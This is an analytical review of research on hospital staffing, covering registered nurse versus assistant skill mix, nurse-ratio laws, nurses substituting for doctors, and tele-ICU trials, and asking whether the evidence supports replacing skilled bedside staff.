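Hospitals that employ many RNs usually differ from other hospitals in other ways too, including the number of doctors. In *Registered nurse, healthcare support worker, medical staffing levels and mortality*, Griffiths, Ball and colleagues (2016) examined this in 137 English trusts (public bodies that each run one or more hospitals), with about 19 million admissions over two years. Deaths among medical patients were 22% higher for each additional occupied bed per RN. When the researchers also accounted for doctors and support workers, the figure fell to 14%, with an interval from 5% lower to 38% higher. The association with doctor staffing remained, with deaths 8% higher for each additional bed per doctor.

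The correlation between RN and doctor staffing was 0.72, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together perfectly. A study that leaves out doctors may therefore credit nurses with lives that doctors saved. The same research group later found this problem again in data from 138 trusts. *Consequences, costs and cost-effectiveness of workforce configurations in English acute hospitals* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2025) reports that each additional bed per RN was associated with 33% higher mortality, but that this fell to a non-significant 7% when the model included the other professions.

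Trust-wide nurse counts are also a crude measure of ward staffing, because they include nurses who work elsewhere. For 31 of the trusts, Griffiths and colleagues therefore used a survey asking ward nurses how many patients they had looked after on their last shift. Mortality was 11% lower in trusts where medical nurses averaged six patients or fewer than in trusts where they averaged more than ten, even after adjusting for doctor staffing. But only two trusts fell into each of those groups, so the result is weak support for a national staffing rule.

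In the 2016 study, trusts with more support workers per bed had higher mortality among medical patients, but the ward survey found no significant association after adjustment. Griffiths and colleagues concluded that large observational studies gave no evidence that support workers could substitute for RNs in keeping patients safe. They could not test whether support workers make RNs more effective, because the staffing figures overlapped too much for the model to isolate this effect.

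A newer English study reaches a similar conclusion. London South Bank University's *Fewer registered nurse hours available to patients linked to higher hospital death* (2026) describes an analysis of 122 trusts from December 2020 to May 2024. Trusts with more deaths than expected provided a median of 4.59 RN hours per patient per day, compared with 5.65 in trusts with fewer deaths than expected. Support staff often filled in where RN hours were low, but this did not appear to reduce mortality.

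The researchers followed the trusts over time, which is better than taking a snapshot. But they were still comparing whole trusts, and the university's account mentions no adjustment for doctors, which weakened the RN result twice before. The period also includes much of the pandemic, when both staffing and deaths were abnormal. Treating the gap of about one hour as the effect of one hour would therefore be a mistake.

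### Following patients day by day

*Nursing Team Composition and Mortality Following Acute Hospital Admission* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2024) compared days on the same wards, linking 626,313 admissions to the daily rosters of 185 wards and other inpatient units in four English trusts between 2015 and 2020. A day counted as short-staffed if nursing hours per patient fell below that ward's own average, which happened on 45% of patient days. The study examined staffing during the first five days of each stay and deaths within 30 days of admission.

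Each day short of RNs raised the hazard of death by 8% (hazard ratio 1.08, interval 1.07 to 1.09). Each day short of support staff raised it by 7% (1.07, interval 1.06 to 1.08). The RN shortfalls were modest, with patients on a short day receiving on average 0.87 fewer RN hours (about 52 minutes) than the usual 5.3.

The researchers then added the RN share to the model. This did not improve the fit, and they found no evidence that the RN share affected deaths. A supporter of replacement could cite this result, which comes from one of the most detailed studies in the field.

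A ward that gives each patient five RN hours and three assistant hours a day has an RN share of 62.5%. If it adds an assistant hour, the share falls to 56%, but no patient loses RN time. If it instead replaces an RN hour with an assistant hour, the share falls to 50% and the ward is short of RNs by its usual standard, which carries the 8% higher hazard for each day. The researchers tested the share in a model that already accounted for these shortfalls. Their result means that the share gave no further information about deaths, so it does not rule out harm from replacing RN hours.

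Griffiths and colleagues warn against reading the result simplistically as support for substitution. A board should ask how many RN hours each patient gets before and after the change, because the RN share falls whether the hospital adds an assistant or removes a nurse.

A Canadian study of 146,349 patients by Rochefort and colleagues also found no link between skill mix and risk of death. Griffiths and colleagues reviewed 27 papers on staffing over time and judged this study to be one of only three at low risk of bias. But the study also found that the risk of death was 2% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of hours worked by RNs with a bachelor's degree, so its null result for skill mix does not show that training is unimportant.

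Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues (2026) studied 82 wards in Japan in *Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay*. The wards employed RNs, a few assistants and no nurses with the lower licence, so skill mix varied little, which makes the study a useful check. The researchers matched patients whose wards were short of nurses during their stay with similar patients whose wards were not. In the short-staffed group 3.1% died, compared with 2.8% in the other group, or about one extra death for every 300 patients. The groups differed by about 28 minutes of nursing a day.

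Day-shift shortages accounted for the difference. Evening and night shortages had no significant link with deaths, but nine hospitals may have been too few to detect one, so this result does not show that a hospital can safely cut its night staff.

### Temporary staff and assistants

Hospitals often fill gaps with temporary staff, either from their own pool, known in England as the bank, or from an outside agency. In the 2024 study, each 10-point rise in the share of RN hours worked by temporary nurses raised the risk of death by 2.3%. Griffiths and colleagues estimated that filling an RN gap lowered the risk by 7.7% with permanent nurses and by 4.1% with temporary nurses. They estimated that filling a gap among assistants lowered it by 4.1% with bank staff and by 1.2% with agency staff.

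Temporary RNs hold the same licence as permanent ones, so the loss of nearly half the benefit suggests that both training and knowing the ward and its patients matter. Alternatively, managers may call in temporary nurses on days that are going badly for other reasons. The evidence is also mixed. In an English study discussed in the 2025 report, Zaranko and colleagues found that bank nurses reduced deaths about as much as permanent ones, but agency staff brought no benefit. A nurse who works by video for several hospitals could be just as unfamiliar with a ward as an agency nurse, though none of these studies covered remote nurses.

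The 2025 report used the daily results in an economic model. The table below shows what would have happened among the study's 31,885 deaths if its estimates are causal. A quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) is one year of life in full health, and the British authority on cost-effectiveness has called £10,000 per QALY exceptional value for money.

| Gap that the hospitals fill | Deaths avoided | Staff cost per QALY gained |
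|---|---|---|
| RNs and assistants, with permanent staff | 6,527 | £2,778 |
| RNs only | 3,627 | £3,532 |
| Assistants only | 3,272 | £1,626 |
| RNs and assistants, with agency staff on equal pay | 2,477 | £7,320 |
| RNs only, for the most acutely ill patients | 333 | £2,701 |
| Assistants only, for the most acutely ill patients | 205 more deaths | Cost without benefit |

Filling gaps among assistants costs less per QALY than filling gaps among RNs, which people who defend RN posts seldom mention. This is a good argument for employing enough assistants, but not for replacing RNs with them, because the model adds missing assistants without removing any RNs.

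The sickest patients are an exception. Griffiths and colleagues defined them as those who scored five or more on the National Early Warning Score, which combines vital signs such as breathing rate and blood pressure. For these patients, a day short of assistants was associated with a 2% lower hazard of death, a result of borderline statistical significance. *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality*, an earlier study of 138,133 patients in one English hospital, found higher mortality when assistant staffing was either low or high.

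One reason could be that an RN who supervises several assistants has less time to look at patients, and may hear about a change later and second-hand. But wards also bring in extra assistants to sit with confused or deteriorating patients, in which case the patients' illness leads to the higher staffing. The 2025 study did not find the same clear rise in deaths at high assistant levels across all patients, so a hospital cannot derive a safe maximum from it.

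### Why the two designs disagree

A cross-sectional study compares hospitals that differ in their doctors, equipment, wealth and patients, and researchers can adjust only for what they have measured. These differences can exaggerate the benefit of RNs, as the doctor figures show, or conceal it. For example, hospitals with sicker patients tend to employ more nurses, which makes well-staffed hospitals look worse than they are. Annual averages also obscure short-term shortages, so a death that follows a badly short-staffed weekend may be recorded at a hospital whose yearly figures look adequate.

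Day-by-day studies avoid most of this, because a ward's building, management and usual medical cover change little from one day to the next. But a permanently low RN share doesn't change from day to day either. The 2024 study compared each ward's staffing with that ward's own average, so a ward that had run with few RNs for years would count as normally staffed on an average day. If a ward permanently replaced RNs, its average would fall and its days would gradually stop counting as short-staffed. The design is therefore good at detecting harm from an unexpected absence but poorly suited to detecting the effect of a lasting change in the team.

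The two designs also cover different lengths of time. Over several years, replacing nurses with assistants could erode the remaining nurses' skills, drive them to resign and leave new nurses without teachers. One short-staffed day on an English ward does not have these effects. Replacement could also work better than a sudden gap, since managers would have time to train the assistants and rearrange the work. Daily estimates don't account for either possibility.

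Lasater and colleagues conclude from the hospital comparison that a lower RN share is likely to cause avoidable deaths even when total hours stay the same. Griffiths and colleagues, working mainly from the daily data, conclude that RNs and assistants both matter and that the evidence does not support substitution as safe or effective. Their results on RN share differ more than their practical conclusions do, since neither found that assistants could make up for missing RNs.

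The American Organization for Nursing Leadership (AONL) objects to using mandated staffing ratios as the main measure of quality. In response to one article, it argued that this focus overlooks clinicians' expertise, how ill the patients are and newer models of care, including virtual nurses. It also cited the fact that labour makes up 60% of hospital expenses as evidence that hospitals do not put cost-cutting first.

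That last point is weak, because the largest item in a budget is also the obvious place to cut. The point about expertise is better, because headcounts don't distinguish a newly qualified nurse from one with 14 years' experience. But if expertise matters that much, it is harder to justify replacing RNs with less-trained staff.

### Laws that changed the staffing

When a law makes hospitals hire nurses, researchers can measure the effect of a deliberate and lasting change. In 2016 Queensland required 27 public hospitals to average at least one nurse for every four patients on medical and surgical wards by day, and one for every seven at night. McHugh and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality, readmissions, and length of stay*, compared these hospitals with 28 that the law did not cover. Two years later, the odds of death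 had fallen by 11% in the hospitals under the law and risen by 7% in the others, though chance could explain that rise.

According to Griffiths and colleagues' 2025 report, meeting the ratios took the equivalent of 167 full-time nurses, cost AU$33 million and prevented an estimated 145 deaths. Shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved about twice that amount. The comparison hospitals make this stronger evidence than a study of a single point in time, but the government did not choose the 27 hospitals at random, and they may have been improving for other reasons.

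Queensland's ratios count both RNs and enrolled nurses, who have a shorter training, so the study tested the number of licensed nurses per patient and did not isolate the effect of the RN share. It also tested an increase in staffing, so it does not show whether the harm from removing a nurse would be larger or smaller than the benefit from adding one.

California's law has been in force for longer, and the evidence on it is less consistent. *Policies to Achieve Hospital Nurse Staffing Adequacy*, from AFT, an American union that represents nurses as well as teachers, reports that deaths and failure to rescue decreased after staffing improved. It acknowledges that some studies found no benefit for falls or pressure ulcers, and suggests that poor measurement and faulty research design could explain this. According to a review by Twigg and colleagues, one such study, by Donaldson and colleagues,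 covered about 196,000 patient days and found no significant change in either outcome.

The union's explanation is plausible for pressure ulcers, since nurses with more time may find and record sores they would otherwise have missed. But advocates who doubt unwelcome results for this reason must apply the same doubt to the results they welcome. Queensland is the better test because it had comparison hospitals. Oregon could provide another, since in June 2026 it moved from one nurse for every five patients on adult medical and surgical wards to one for every four.

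### Nurses in place of doctors

The best evidence for replacement comes from studies of substitution between professions. In *Nurses as substitutes for doctors in primary care*, a Cochrane review, Laurant and colleagues (2018) examined 18 randomised trials. Nurses' patients had health outcomes similar to or slightly better than those of doctors' patients, and they were somewhat more satisfied. But nurses' consultations took longer and their patients returned slightly more often, which offset some of the savings from nurses' lower pay.

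These randomised trials are stronger evidence than the ward studies, but the nurses in them were qualified professionals, often with extra training for the role, so the trials do not show that an assistant with a few weeks' training can replace an RN. The settings also differ. A patient with high blood pressure usually has a known diagnosis, and the nurse has a chance to correct a poor decision at the next visit, whereas a patient who is bleeding internally after an operation may need treatment within an hour.

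In *The Productivity of Professions*, Chan and Chen (2022) studied nurse practitioners in 44 emergency departments, a setting with less room for error. Nurse practitioners are RNs with postgraduate training in diagnosis and prescribing. The departments belonged to the Veterans Health Administration, the US health service for former members of the armed forces, which at the end of 2016 allowed nurse practitioners to work without a doctor's supervision.

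Departments tend to send easier cases to nurse practitioners, so a direct comparison would have been unfair. Chan and Chen instead compared patients who arrived when more nurse practitioners were on duty with those who arrived when fewer were. The number on duty affected whom a patient saw but should have had little to do with how ill the patient was, so the two groups could stand in for those in a randomised trial.

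On this comparison, nurse practitioners kept patients in the department 11% longer, and their patients had 20% more preventable hospital admissions over the next 30 days. Performance also varied widely within each profession. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner would perform better than a randomly chosen doctor 38% of the time. Qualifications are therefore useful for comparing groups but are a poor guide to how well one person performs, so a hospital that can measure individual performance should do so.

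### Work that tolerates substitution

Work suits a less-trained substitute when someone has already made the diagnosis, there are few sensible decisions to choose between, errors become apparent before they do serious harm, and the substitute can get help quickly. Follow-up of stable long-term illness in primary care often meets all these conditions. Emergency medicine often doesn't meet the condition about diagnosis, because most of the job is finding out what is wrong.

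Ward nursing combines both kinds of work in the same hour. Helping a patient to eat, wash or walk suits a trained assistant, and the 7% higher hazard on days short of support staff suggests this help protects patients. An assistant can also measure a pulse, but it takes more knowledge to recognise that a normal pulse is wrong for a patient whose drug should have slowed it. If a hospital gives the whole round of observations to an assistant, it needs to decide who will make that judgement and when that person will see the patient.

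Nobody can perfectly sort patients by risk in advance. A patient recovering well at noon may be septic by evening, leaving an assistant who was assigned an easy case with a hard one. Substitution is safer where hospitals promptly transfer patients to someone with more training when their risk rises. But somebody has to notice the rise, and the hospital may have lost that skill when it replaced its more skilled staff.

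### Deaths, recorded errors and AI

The large studies above measured deaths, readmissions and length of stay, but did not count caught errors. Nurses might prevent deaths by catching errors, giving antibiotics on time or getting patients out of bed, and a mortality ratio does not separate the three. The 7% from Lasater and colleagues is therefore not an estimate of how much the catch rate falls. The catch rate could fall by much more, because most missed errors do not kill anyone.

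A count of recorded errors cannot by itself distinguish a safer ward from one where staff notice or report fewer errors. In the 2025 report, Griffiths and colleagues found *more* incident reports when staffing was higher, and attributed this to better detection and reporting. The report also lists a Chinese study of neurology and neurosurgery patients by Pang and colleagues, in which teams with 75% RNs had 50% higher odds of urinary infections but 32% lower odds of medication errors than teams made up entirely of RNs. The mixed teams may have made fewer medication errors, or they may have noticed or reported fewer of them.

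A hospital that sees incident reports fall after replacing skilled staff should investigate before treating the fall as an improvement. If infections or emergency transfers rise over the same months, it is more likely that staff are detecting fewer errors.

None of these studies tested AI. Most of the data come from 2020 or earlier, and no study compared a ward with fewer RNs and a warning tool to a ward that kept its RNs. Such a tool could reduce the harm, or it could add errors that less-trained staff would have to catch. A hospital can use the staffing results as a starting estimate of the risk of removing RNs, but they give it no basis for lowering that estimate because it uses the software.

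## Judging tele-ICU as evidence for running intensive care with fewer specialists on site

In tele-ICU, doctors and nurses elsewhere watch or advise an intensive care unit (ICU) by video and data link. The doctors are usually intensivists, who specialise in intensive care and are scarce in many countries. Hospitals have experimented with remote intensive care since the 1970s, and a board considering replacing staff will probably be shown studies of it. Even when the results are good, most of these studies cannot show that a hospital needs fewer intensivists on site, because the units studied kept their own staff and added remote help.

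### How tele-ICU works

In the most common tele-ICU arrangement, staff at a central hub watch patients in several ICUs at once (Midega, Hohmann and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of Tele-Intensive Care Units on the Clinical Outcomes*). *Effectiveness and Cost Analysis of Implementation of Tele-ICU* (Kikuyama, Ohbe and colleagues, 2026) describes a hub that opened at a Tokyo university hospital in April 2018. Software gathers each patient's data and rates how ill they are. A hub nurse is responsible for up to 50 patients and contacts the unit by video when one is getting worse. The hub's intensivist then advises the doctor on site, who decides what to do and gives the orders. In the ICUs, each nurse has at most two patients. The hub nurse can spot a patient's falling blood pressure remotely, but someone at the bedside has to examine the patient, give the drug and see whether it works.

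Other programmes use scheduled rounds. A remote intensivist joins the local team by video at a fixed hour, reviews each patient and agrees a plan that lasts until the next round. Nobody monitors the patients remotely between rounds.

The cheapest arrangement is an on-call specialist who joins by video, often on a cart-mounted screen, when the local team asks for help. The hospital does not have to wire every bed or pay a contractor. But the local team has to recognise that it needs help, so the specialist will not hear about a problem that nobody at the bedside notices.

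Programmes also differ in who may give orders. Pscheidl, Benstoem and colleagues (2025) reviewed 26 controlled studies in *Telemedicine in adult intensive care*. In 12, the remote staff gave advice and made some treatment decisions, in seven they only advised, and in one they only made decisions. The other six had special rules or did not report the arrangement. Only one study gave full authority to the remote side, a pharmacist who managed sedation. In Tokyo, the remote intensivists could not order treatment but had full authority over transfers to the university hospital's ICU.

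A tele-ICU programme relies on skilled staff at the bedside. A remote doctor who only advises needs a colleague on site who can judge the advice and carry it out. If the remote doctor gives the orders, the bedside nurse may be the last person able to stop a wrong one.

A 2021 meta-analysis by Kalvelage and colleagues linked stronger remote authority to fewer deaths and shorter stays. Carina Benstoem co-wrote both that analysis and the 2025 review, which notes that the analysis pooled adjusted and unadjusted results from non-randomised studies. The 2025 reviewers found no study that directly compared one type of tele-ICU with another.

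### The early before-and-after studies

The best-known early success came from the University of Massachusetts. *Hospital Mortality, Length of Stay, and Preventable Complications Among Critically Ill Patients* (Lilly et al., 2011) compared 1,529 patients treated before tele-ICU began with 4,761 treated afterward. Hospital mortality fell from 13.6% to 11.8%, or about one fewer death for every 55 patients.

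Those percentages give an odds ratio of about 0.85. Pscheidl and colleagues list an adjusted odds ratio of 0.37 for deaths inside the ICU, which looks like a far larger benefit. But they adjusted for how ill the patients were, how closely staff followed best practice and how many complications occurred. The programme was meant to change the last two, so the adjusted figure is hard to interpret. The hospital also redesigned its care when it installed the link, so the remote specialists may not explain all of the improvement.

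Sadaka and colleagues (2013), in *Telemedicine Intervention Improves ICU Outcomes*, reported an even bigger drop among 2,823 patients, with ICU deaths falling from 7.9% to 3.8%. Hospital deaths fell less, from 8.8% to 6.9%, and chance could explain that change. Deaths after patients had left the ICU therefore rose from 0.9% to 3.1% of all patients. Counting the whole hospital stay removes more than half of the apparent gain. When a proposal gives only ICU deaths, a board should ask for hospital deaths or deaths within a fixed number of days.

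In *Impact of an Intensive Care Unit Telemedicine Program on Patient Outcomes*, Nassar and colleagues (2014) found no benefit from tele-ICU among about 7,000 Veterans Health Administration patients. Length of stay hardly changed. The odds ratio for death in the ICU was 1.07, but the interval, 0.60 to 1.91, is wide enough to include a large benefit or serious harm. Pscheidl and colleagues found that, of the six non-randomised studies with adjusted figures for ICU deaths, three favoured tele-ICU and three showed no clear difference.

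The Tokyo study used a better version of the before-and-after design. Kikuyama and colleagues followed 26,684 patients over eight years and estimated how far deaths departed from their earlier trend. Hospital mortality dropped by 2.62 percentage points when the hub opened, but then rose by 0.67 points a year relative to that trend. At that rate, the advantage would have disappeared after about four years, when the study ended. The pandemic fell in the second half of that period and may account for some of the rise.

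The Tokyo results by unit matter more for the question of replacement. Deaths fell in the general ICU, which already had strong intensivist cover on site. The researchers did not see a drop in the two units with thinner cover, where a hospital would most want remote specialists to fill the gap. Those units were smaller and the comparison was exploratory, so this is only a hint that a hub may not be able to stand in for missing specialists.

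### The three randomised trials

The largest trial, TELESCOPE, randomised 30 ICUs in Brazilian public hospitals, 15 to tele-ICU and 15 to usual care. Before the trial, none had structured daily rounds led by an on-site intensivist, so they had plenty of room to improve. On weekdays a remote intensivist led a video round with the local team. The programme also supplied treatment protocols, online training and a monthly review of each unit's results.

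Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises trials, reports results for 15,230 patients. ICU stays averaged 8.1 days with tele-ICU and 7.1 days without. After adjustment, stays were 8.2% longer with tele-ICU (confidence interval 5.4% shorter to 23.8% longer). In hospital, 41.6% of tele-ICU patients died, compared with 40.2% of the others. The tele-ICU patients were somewhat sicker on arrival, and the adjusted odds ratio for death was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.78 to 1.12).

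TELESCOPE had about 15,000 patients, but patients in the same ICU share its staff and habits, so their results tend to be alike and each patient adds less information. Pscheidl and colleagues allowed for this in their review when they assessed deaths in the ICU. TELESCOPE had about 508 patients per unit, and the reviewers assumed a correlation of 0.018 between patients in the same unit. They therefore divided the number of patients by 1 + (507 × 0.018), or about 10, which left the equivalent of 1,505 independent patients. Their risk ratio for ICU death was 1.09, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.26.

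TELESCOPE's planners had used the same correlation, 0.018, for length of stay. Dos Santos, Chaves and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical analysis plan for a stepped-wedge cluster randomized clinical trial*, later estimated it at 0.10 from the trial's own data. The trial was therefore less able to detect shorter stays than its planners expected, although its published interval makes a large reduction unlikely.

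The programme was also only partly delivered. Remote rounds took place on 68% of the days they were due, and units held 62% of the monthly meetings. Lantry, in a commentary for the Society of Critical Care Medicine, thought the inconsistent rounds limited what the trial could show. Nearly three-quarters of the patients arrived after the pandemic began, when a shortage of beds elsewhere could have kept people in the ICU whatever advice the unit received.

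ERIC, a trial in and around Berlin, had more success in changing care. It introduced tele-ICU to groups of hospitals in random order and enrolled 1,463 patients (Spies, Paul and colleagues, 2023, *Effectiveness of an intensive care telehealth programme to improve process quality (ERIC)*). A senior intensivist and a nurse at the Charité hospital held a daily 20-minute video round for each patient, and an intensivist was available for urgent questions at any hour. Local staff made the final decisions. The researchers checked each day whether care met eight German quality standards.

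| Standard of care | Met without tele-ICU | Met with tele-ICU | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedation, pain and delirium | 8.4% | 32.9% | 5.3 |
| Talking with patient and family | 85.1% | 97.5% | 6.8 |
| Early movement | 91.7% | 97.2% | 3.2 |
| Early feeding | 89.3% | 93.0% | 1.6 |
| Ventilator settings | 95.2% | 97.8% | 2.2 |
| Treating infection | 99.4% | 99.9% | 4.4 |
| Weaning from the ventilator | 99.4% | 99.9% | 9.0 |
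| Daily team rounds | 97.7% | 98.5% | 1.6 |

All the improvements except the one in team rounds were statistically significant. The largest odds ratio, for weaning patients from the ventilator, corresponds to a gain of only half a percentage point, because the units were already meeting that standard nearly every day. The improvement in sedation, pain and delirium care was large in both odds ratio and percentage points.

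Better care did not clearly lead to better outcomes. By 180 days, 26.5% of patients treated with tele-ICU had died, compared with 25.9% of those treated without it. After adjustment for illness, the hazard ratio was 0.85, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.07. The median ICU stay was six days with tele-ICU and five without, a difference that chance could explain. *The impact of an intensive care telemedicine program on weaning* (Adam, Grunow and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the ERIC data and found improvements in parts of the weaning process but no change in how often weaning succeeded.

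Marx, Greiner and colleagues (2022), in *An Innovative Telemedical Network to Improve Infectious Disease Management*, ran the other German trial, in which university hospitals advised smaller ones. Staff with remote support followed sepsis guidance more closely and gave antibiotics more promptly. However, 9.8% of the tele-ICU patients died in the ICU, compared with 4.2% of the others. This difference is weak evidence against tele-ICU, because staff mainly used the service for their sickest patients. After the researchers adjusted for illness, the odds ratio was 1.28, with an interval from 0.91 to 1.79. The tele-ICU patients in ERIC were also sicker, so randomising the order in which hospitals start does not guarantee a fair comparison between patients.

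Pscheidl and colleagues considered the randomised and non-randomised studies together and judged the evidence on deaths and quality of life to be of very low certainty. They did not calculate an average effect because the programmes and hospitals differed too much. They had moderate confidence in one result, TELESCOPE's finding that tele-ICU probably makes little or no difference to the length of an ICU stay.

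### Why a trial of addition cannot justify removal

ISGlobal's *Large Clinical Trial Calls into Question a Physician-Based Telemedicine Model* (2024) states that the Brazilian units received remote rounds "in addition to the usual care", and Spies and colleagues describe ERIC in nearly the same words. Neither trial removed doctors or nurses from the bedside. The units in Midega's study did not have an intensivist on site every day, which makes them more like a hospital that has cut its on-site specialists. But the remote rounds were still added to local teams of doctors, nurses and physiotherapists, and every unit received them, so the study had no comparison group.

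Suppose the staff on site catch 70 of every 100 errors, and together with a remote team they catch 80. A trial that adds the remote team to the existing staff measures the ten extra catches, but not how many errors the remote team would catch alone. That number would be 10 if the remote team notices only what the bedside staff miss, and 80 if it notices everything that either group notices. The trial result would therefore be the same whether removing the bedside specialists left the catch rate at 80% or reduced it to 10%.

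A trial that finds no benefit from adding a remote team also leaves it unclear how well that team would do alone. If on-site staff catch 70 of every 100 errors, and the total stays at 70 when the remote team joins, the remote team alone might catch all 70 or none of them. TELESCOPE therefore shows neither that remote intensivists would be poor substitutes for on-site specialists nor that the two are equivalent.

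The example also assumes that the remote team would see as much after the cut as before. But the team learns a great deal from the people at the bedside, who examine the patient, enter the readings and answer its questions. Adriano Pereira, who co-led TELESCOPE, told ISGlobal that some units may have lacked the resources or staff to benefit fully. HealthDay's *Tele-ICU Rounds Ineffective in Shortening ICU Stay for Patients* (2024) also reports the researchers' view that the local site needs an adequate structure and qualified people. If they are right, cutting local staff would weaken the service meant to replace them.

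Pscheidl and colleagues looked for figures on how often staff correctly detected disease, the outcome that matters most to this argument, and found none in the 26 studies. Most of the studies described usual care poorly or not at all, so a hospital often cannot tell from them how many specialists were on site when the remote service began.

A second Brazilian trial, TELESCOPE 2, tests a fuller service in 25 ICUs. *Evaluation of the clinical impact of different telemedicine practices in intensive care* (Pereira, Barbeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes weekday rounds with a remote intensivist, supported by remote nurses, physiotherapists and pharmacists. Intensivists with management training also help each unit with safety and patient flow. The units started the service in random order, and the researchers expect 18,750 to 25,000 patients. They designed the trial to detect a fall of 1.1 days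 in an average ICU stay of eight days.

The researchers expected to finish collecting data in January 2026. The analysis plan they published that October contains no results, and they settled it before closing the database. A good result would strengthen the case for adding a remote team, but it would not show that the local team could shrink, because every participating ICU had to have doctors and nurses on site 24 hours a day and a physiotherapist for at least 18. The researchers also decided against a data monitoring committee, the independent group that usually watches a trial for harm, partly because staff on site would always validate the decisions, which means they were relying on the bedside team to catch the remote team's errors.

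### The Cleveland neuro-ICU

*The Case for Telemedicine-Enhanced Nighttime Staffing in a Neuro-ICU* (Udeh, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) is one study that did test replacement, in a 24-bed Cleveland Clinic unit for patients with brain and spinal conditions. Until June 2017 an intensivist was in the unit day and night. From July 2017 the intensivists worked there only by day, and advanced practice nurses, a group that includes nurse practitioners, covered the nights with trainee doctors. They could reach an intensivist at home by phone or, for problems such as a sudden neurological change or a doubtful brainwave recording, by a video cart.

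| | July 2016 to June 2017 | July 2017 to June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Intensivists on the staff | 9 | 5 |
| Advanced practice nurses | 8 | 10 |
| Intensivist at night | In the unit | On call |
| Patients | 1,542 | 1,531 |
| Deaths in the ICU | 150 (9.7%) | 96 (6.3%) |
| Median ICU stay | 2.1 days | 2.2 days |
| Median hospital stay | 7.0 days | 7.5 days |

Adjusted for how ill the patients were, the odds of dying in the ICU were 41% lower in the second year. ICU stays were 10% longer and hospital stays 13% longer. Udeh and colleagues conclude that the new arrangement provided care that was at least as good with fewer staff. This result is very convenient for managers, so it needs careful checking.

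The second year had 96 deaths, 53 fewer than the roughly 149 expected at the first year's death rate. The staff used the video cart a median of 10.5 times a month, or about 126 times in the year. If the video service prevented those deaths, it saved one life for every two or three times it was used. The staffing change could otherwise explain the drop only if intensivists working at night had been causing about 50 deaths a year, which is no easier to believe.

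Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the interval for the odds ratio was 0.43 to 0.82. Neurological cases rose from 69% to 76% of admissions, but at the first year's death rate for each type of illness, this change would have prevented only about four deaths. Something else probably changed between the two years. Udeh and colleagues suggest continuing quality improvement may have played a part, although they also write that nothing but the staffing changed. They say it is difficult to conclude that remote cover lowered mortality.

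End-of-life decisions may also explain the result. Udeh and colleagues cite a study by Kerlin and colleagues, which suggested that these decisions explain why some ICUs without a doctor at night have lower mortality. With no intensivist in the unit overnight, a decision to stop life support might wait until morning, or until the patient had moved to a ward or hospice. Fewer patients would then die in the ICU and stays would be longer, which is the pattern in Cleveland. The Cleveland study reports deaths in the ICU but not in the hospital as a whole, so we can't tell from it whether this happened.

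Whatever lowered the death rate could also have hidden harm from the staffing change. If better treatment would have brought deaths down to 5% with the old staffing, a rate of 6.3% would mean the change caused about 20 extra deaths. Data from one unit over two consecutive years cannot rule this out. A neighbouring ICU that had kept its night intensivists would have been a useful comparison.

In a business case, the longer stays deserve more attention than the fall in deaths. Average hospital stays rose from about 10 days to about 11. Over 1,531 patients, one extra day each would fill about four beds all year. Udeh and colleagues argue that the last day of a stay is cheap, citing an American study from 2000 that put its cost at about $430. At that price the extra days would cost roughly $660,000 a year, to be weighed against the savings from paying two advanced practice nurses instead of four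 intensivists. A full hospital would also lose the use of those beds for other patients. Like the fall in deaths, the longer stays may have had other causes, such as a shortage of rehabilitation places.

The hospital did not count how often the night team phoned the intensivist or called one in. Phone calls were the main way of asking for help, so the 10.5 video calls could be a small part of the specialists' night work. If the team phoned often, the unit still depended heavily on intensivists and had only moved them off site. A hospital copying the scheme would need these counts to decide how many intensivists to keep on call and whether they could safely work the next day.

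The staffing change was also limited. The number of intensivists fell from nine to five, but an intensivist still worked in the unit for 12 hours a day. The substitutes had advanced training, trainee doctors were present, and the rest of the staffing stayed the same. The study is not evidence for replacing bedside nurses, or for using assistants or AI in place of the night team.

### Night-time intensivists

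Better evidence for the Cleveland arrangement comes from a trial that didn't use video. In *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit*, Kerlin and colleagues (2013) studied a medical ICU at an American teaching hospital for a year. They randomly assigned blocks of nights to have either an intensivist in the unit or trainee doctors who could telephone one. Patients did no better in length of stay or survival when the intensivist was there.

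The trial tested replacement directly because it compared an on-site specialist with one on the phone. Random assignment also removed the main weakness of the Cleveland study, since any improvement in care during the year would have affected nights with and without an on-site specialist. Kerlin and colleagues later reviewed the wider research for the American Thoracic Society and again found no clear improvement in survival or length of stay from adding intensivists at night.

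Daytime care probably explains part of this. *Nighttime Intensivist Staffing and Mortality in Critically Ill Patients* (Wallace et al., 2012) found that mortality was lower with an intensivist on at night in units where specialists were less involved during the day, but no different where intensivists already managed patients closely during the day. A night team has less to work out alone when an expert has examined the patient that afternoon and left a clear plan.

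A hospital with intensivists in the unit every day and capable doctors or advanced practice nurses there every night can therefore make a reasonable case for moving its night intensivists to on-call work. The change would also spare them night shifts, which contribute to burnout in a specialty that is hard to recruit. A small hospital with no daytime intensivist and no trainees cannot rely on the same evidence, even though such hospitals are the most likely to be offered tele-ICU.

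### Bedside skill and the training of doctors

A remote specialist could teach local staff or make them dependent on remote help. ERIC and TELESCOPE both included training, but the researchers measured care while the service was running, so the results do not show what local staff could do without the service.

In ERIC, adherence to three of the standards, for weaning, communication and early movement, declined over time. Spies and colleagues compare this to the way the effects of educational programmes fade, and suggest that staff may need repeated training. The decline is an indirect sign that the units had not fully absorbed the remote team's methods, though other pressures on the staff could also have caused it.

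Midega and colleagues expected units that took part in more remote rounds to learn from them, which would benefit all their patients. They found that a unit's level of participation had no independent link with deaths or length of stay. Patients whom the remote team discussed on at least half of their days did have lower odds of death, with an odds ratio of 0.52 and an interval that only just excluded 1. This fits a service that helps the patients discussed without changing the unit's general practice. But the study covered only 16 units, during the first year of the pandemic, and the patients discussed more often were also less ill.

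The Cleveland change could have helped or harmed trainees. A trainee alone at night with an advanced practice nurse has to form a judgement before telephoning, which is good practice for becoming an intensivist, but no longer has a specialist nearby to point out what they have missed. Udeh and colleagues did not measure supervision, learning or the trainees' errors.

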